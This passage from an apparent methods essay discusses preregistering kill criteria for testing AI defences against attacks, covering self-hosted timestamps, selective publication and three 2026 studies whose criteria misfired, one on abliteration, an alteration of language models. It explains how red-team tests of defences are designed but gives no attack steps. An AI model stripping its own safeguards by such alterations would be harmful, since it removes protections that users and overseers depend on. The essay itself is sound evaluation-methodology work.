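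A kill criterion can leave the choice of attack methods open. Attackers have to explore, so fixing every prompt in advance would weaken the attack and make the test less severe. The team can instead fix the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, as well as the judge and the threshold, and let the attacker try anything within those limits.

The template by Hofman and colleagues sets a similar limit for prediction research. Before the first registration, researchers may look at the structure of their data, such as missing values and the range of each variable, but not at how the variables relate to the outcome. They then register the problem and the measure of success, develop their models freely, and register again before the final test. A defence team could likewise register its claim, build the defence, and register the finished version before attacking it.

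Researchers can still look at the results first and register afterwards. Socart imagines Hippocrates noticing a pattern among ten wounded soldiers and then registering only the hypothesis that the pattern supports. Zeny proposes registering before any data exist. Socart objects that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few language papers introduce new data. This objection applies less to defence research because every new attack attempt produces new data, although many attempts reuse the same public lists of harmful requests.

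Preregistration might even make selective publication worse. Socart warns that if reviewers still prefer positive results, researchers will register the studies they expect to succeed. Guaranteed publication would remove that incentive.

### What a self-hosted date can prove

Chen's paper indexes seventeen registrations, with the date of each rule and each result. Chen is unusually candid about the weaknesses of such dates. In fifteen registrations, the rule came between about one hour and nearly three days before the result. In another, the thresholds and the result entered the project's version history together, so nothing shows which came first. Chen withdrew the remaining registration before any training.

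Two of the fifteen dates have only file timestamps as evidence, on a disk Chen could write to. Chen later added the outcome to one of these files, which replaced the timestamp and made the interval impossible to check. An earlier version of the index gave one interval as 23 hours 41 minutes when it was 10 hours 30 minutes. Rebuilding the table from the original records with a script revealed the mistake. Even a version history requires some trust, because the author's computer supplies the date of each entry.

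A reader who is unsure whether the criterion was fixed can average over the two possibilities. If the reader thinks fixed and movable are equally likely, in the example with one working defence in five, then working defences pass 87.5% of the time on average and useless ones 22.5%. A pass then raises the probability that the defence works from 20% to about 49%, compared with 80% for a criterion known to be fixed and 37% for a movable one. A timestamp from an outside service, like those Panossian used, removes much of this doubt with very little effort.

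Readers cannot tell from a dated plan whether the team registered other plans and never published the results. A team could register and test five versions of a defence and publish only one that passed. If all five versions are useless, at least one would still pass 23% of the time, while a team with five working versions would almost always have a pass to publish. The probability that the defence works, given a published pass, is then about 52%, even though the date on the plan is genuine. A public registry helps only if it shows all of a team's registrations, including the abandoned ones.

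### Three criteria that misfired

Authors can also set a bar that is too easy to clear, whether or not they mean to. Three studies from 2026, none of them about a defence, show how a criterion set in good faith can fail to test the claim.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, compared two ways of finding the decisive step in an AI coding agent's work. In one, a language model judge read the whole record and picked a step. In the other, the researchers replayed the work from several points to estimate which step had changed the outcome. They predicted that the two methods would disagree in 40% to 75% of cases, and would count the prediction as false if the figure was below 20%. The methods disagreed in 68 of 70 cases (97.1%), which the researchers first recorded as confirming the direction of their prediction.

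They later withdrew that reading. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 190 effects estimated by replay was significant, so the step chosen by that method was little better than a random pick. The judge was choosing among about 20 steps, and He and colleagues estimated that noise alone would produce about 97% disagreement. With such an unreliable reference, disagreement was very unlikely to fall below 20%, however the judge chose. In the probability example's terms, a and b were almost equal, so a pass carried almost no information.

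Writing the criterion did help in one way, by making the researchers ask what they would see if there were no effect. That question exposed a flaw in another test, which compared a judge who could see the whole record with one who could see only the beginning. The shorter record originally stopped just before the step that the replay method had chosen, so the second judge would have picked earlier steps even without any bias. After the researchers changed the cut-off to a fixed fraction of the record, seeing the later steps moved the judge's choice later in 59 of 70 cases. This result does not depend on the unreliable replay estimates.

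Chen's criterion was too strict. On one model, most orderings of the training data had produced nearly the same mix of the two conventions. To confirm this on a second model, Chen required the spread between these orderings to be no more than two units, where a unit is a measure of the noise between runs. The spread was 2.85 units, so the replication failed. But by the same calculation, the spread in the published result on the first model was 2.18 units, so even an exact replication would have failed. Chen could have checked this before the run.

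Chen attributes the miss to the registration but still reports it as the official outcome. A different measure, which counts how many distinguishable groups the orderings form, gives two on both models. Chen labels this measure as chosen after the fact, so it can suggest that the finding replicated but cannot change the official outcome. In another registered experiment, Chen kept the training step size constant instead of letting it shrink. The spread on the first model grew to 11.63 units, and Chen withdrew the general claim that these orderings make no difference.

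In the third study, almost no data fell in the range that the criterion covered. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examined how one kind of alteration to a language model affects behaviour that it was not meant to change. Two models and an altered version of each made 21,600 predictions in total about whether a share price would rise or fall, and stated their confidence from 0 to 1. Fafuła predicted that the original models would give low confidence (0.45 or less) more often than the altered ones. No version gave confidence that low in more than 0.2% of its 5,400 predictions.

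Under the cut-off set in advance, neither version of the Gemma model ever gave low confidence. The two versions of the Qwen model differed by 0.15 percentage points in the predicted direction, or about 8 cases, and the 95% interval excluded zero. Under a rule that required only statistical significance, this would have counted as support. Fafuła judged the difference negligible and reported the prediction as not confirmed. With a cut-off of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, the altered Gemma model gave low confidence in 30% of cases and the original in 16%, the reverse of the prediction. The paper reports both cut-offs and labels the second as exploratory.

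All three problems were detectable before the main experiment. He and colleagues could have tested their rule on random picks, Chen could have checked the published result against the bar, and Fafuła could have looked at the range of confidence values in a small trial run.

The team with the email assistant can do the same for its rule that R / U must not exceed 0.75. If 60% of attacks succeed against the undefended assistant and each run has 100 attempts, a defence that does nothing would pass less than 1% of the time. A defence that truly lowers attack success to 36% would pass about 93% of the time. But if only 5% of attacks succeed against the undefended assistant, a defence that does nothing would pass about a third of the time.
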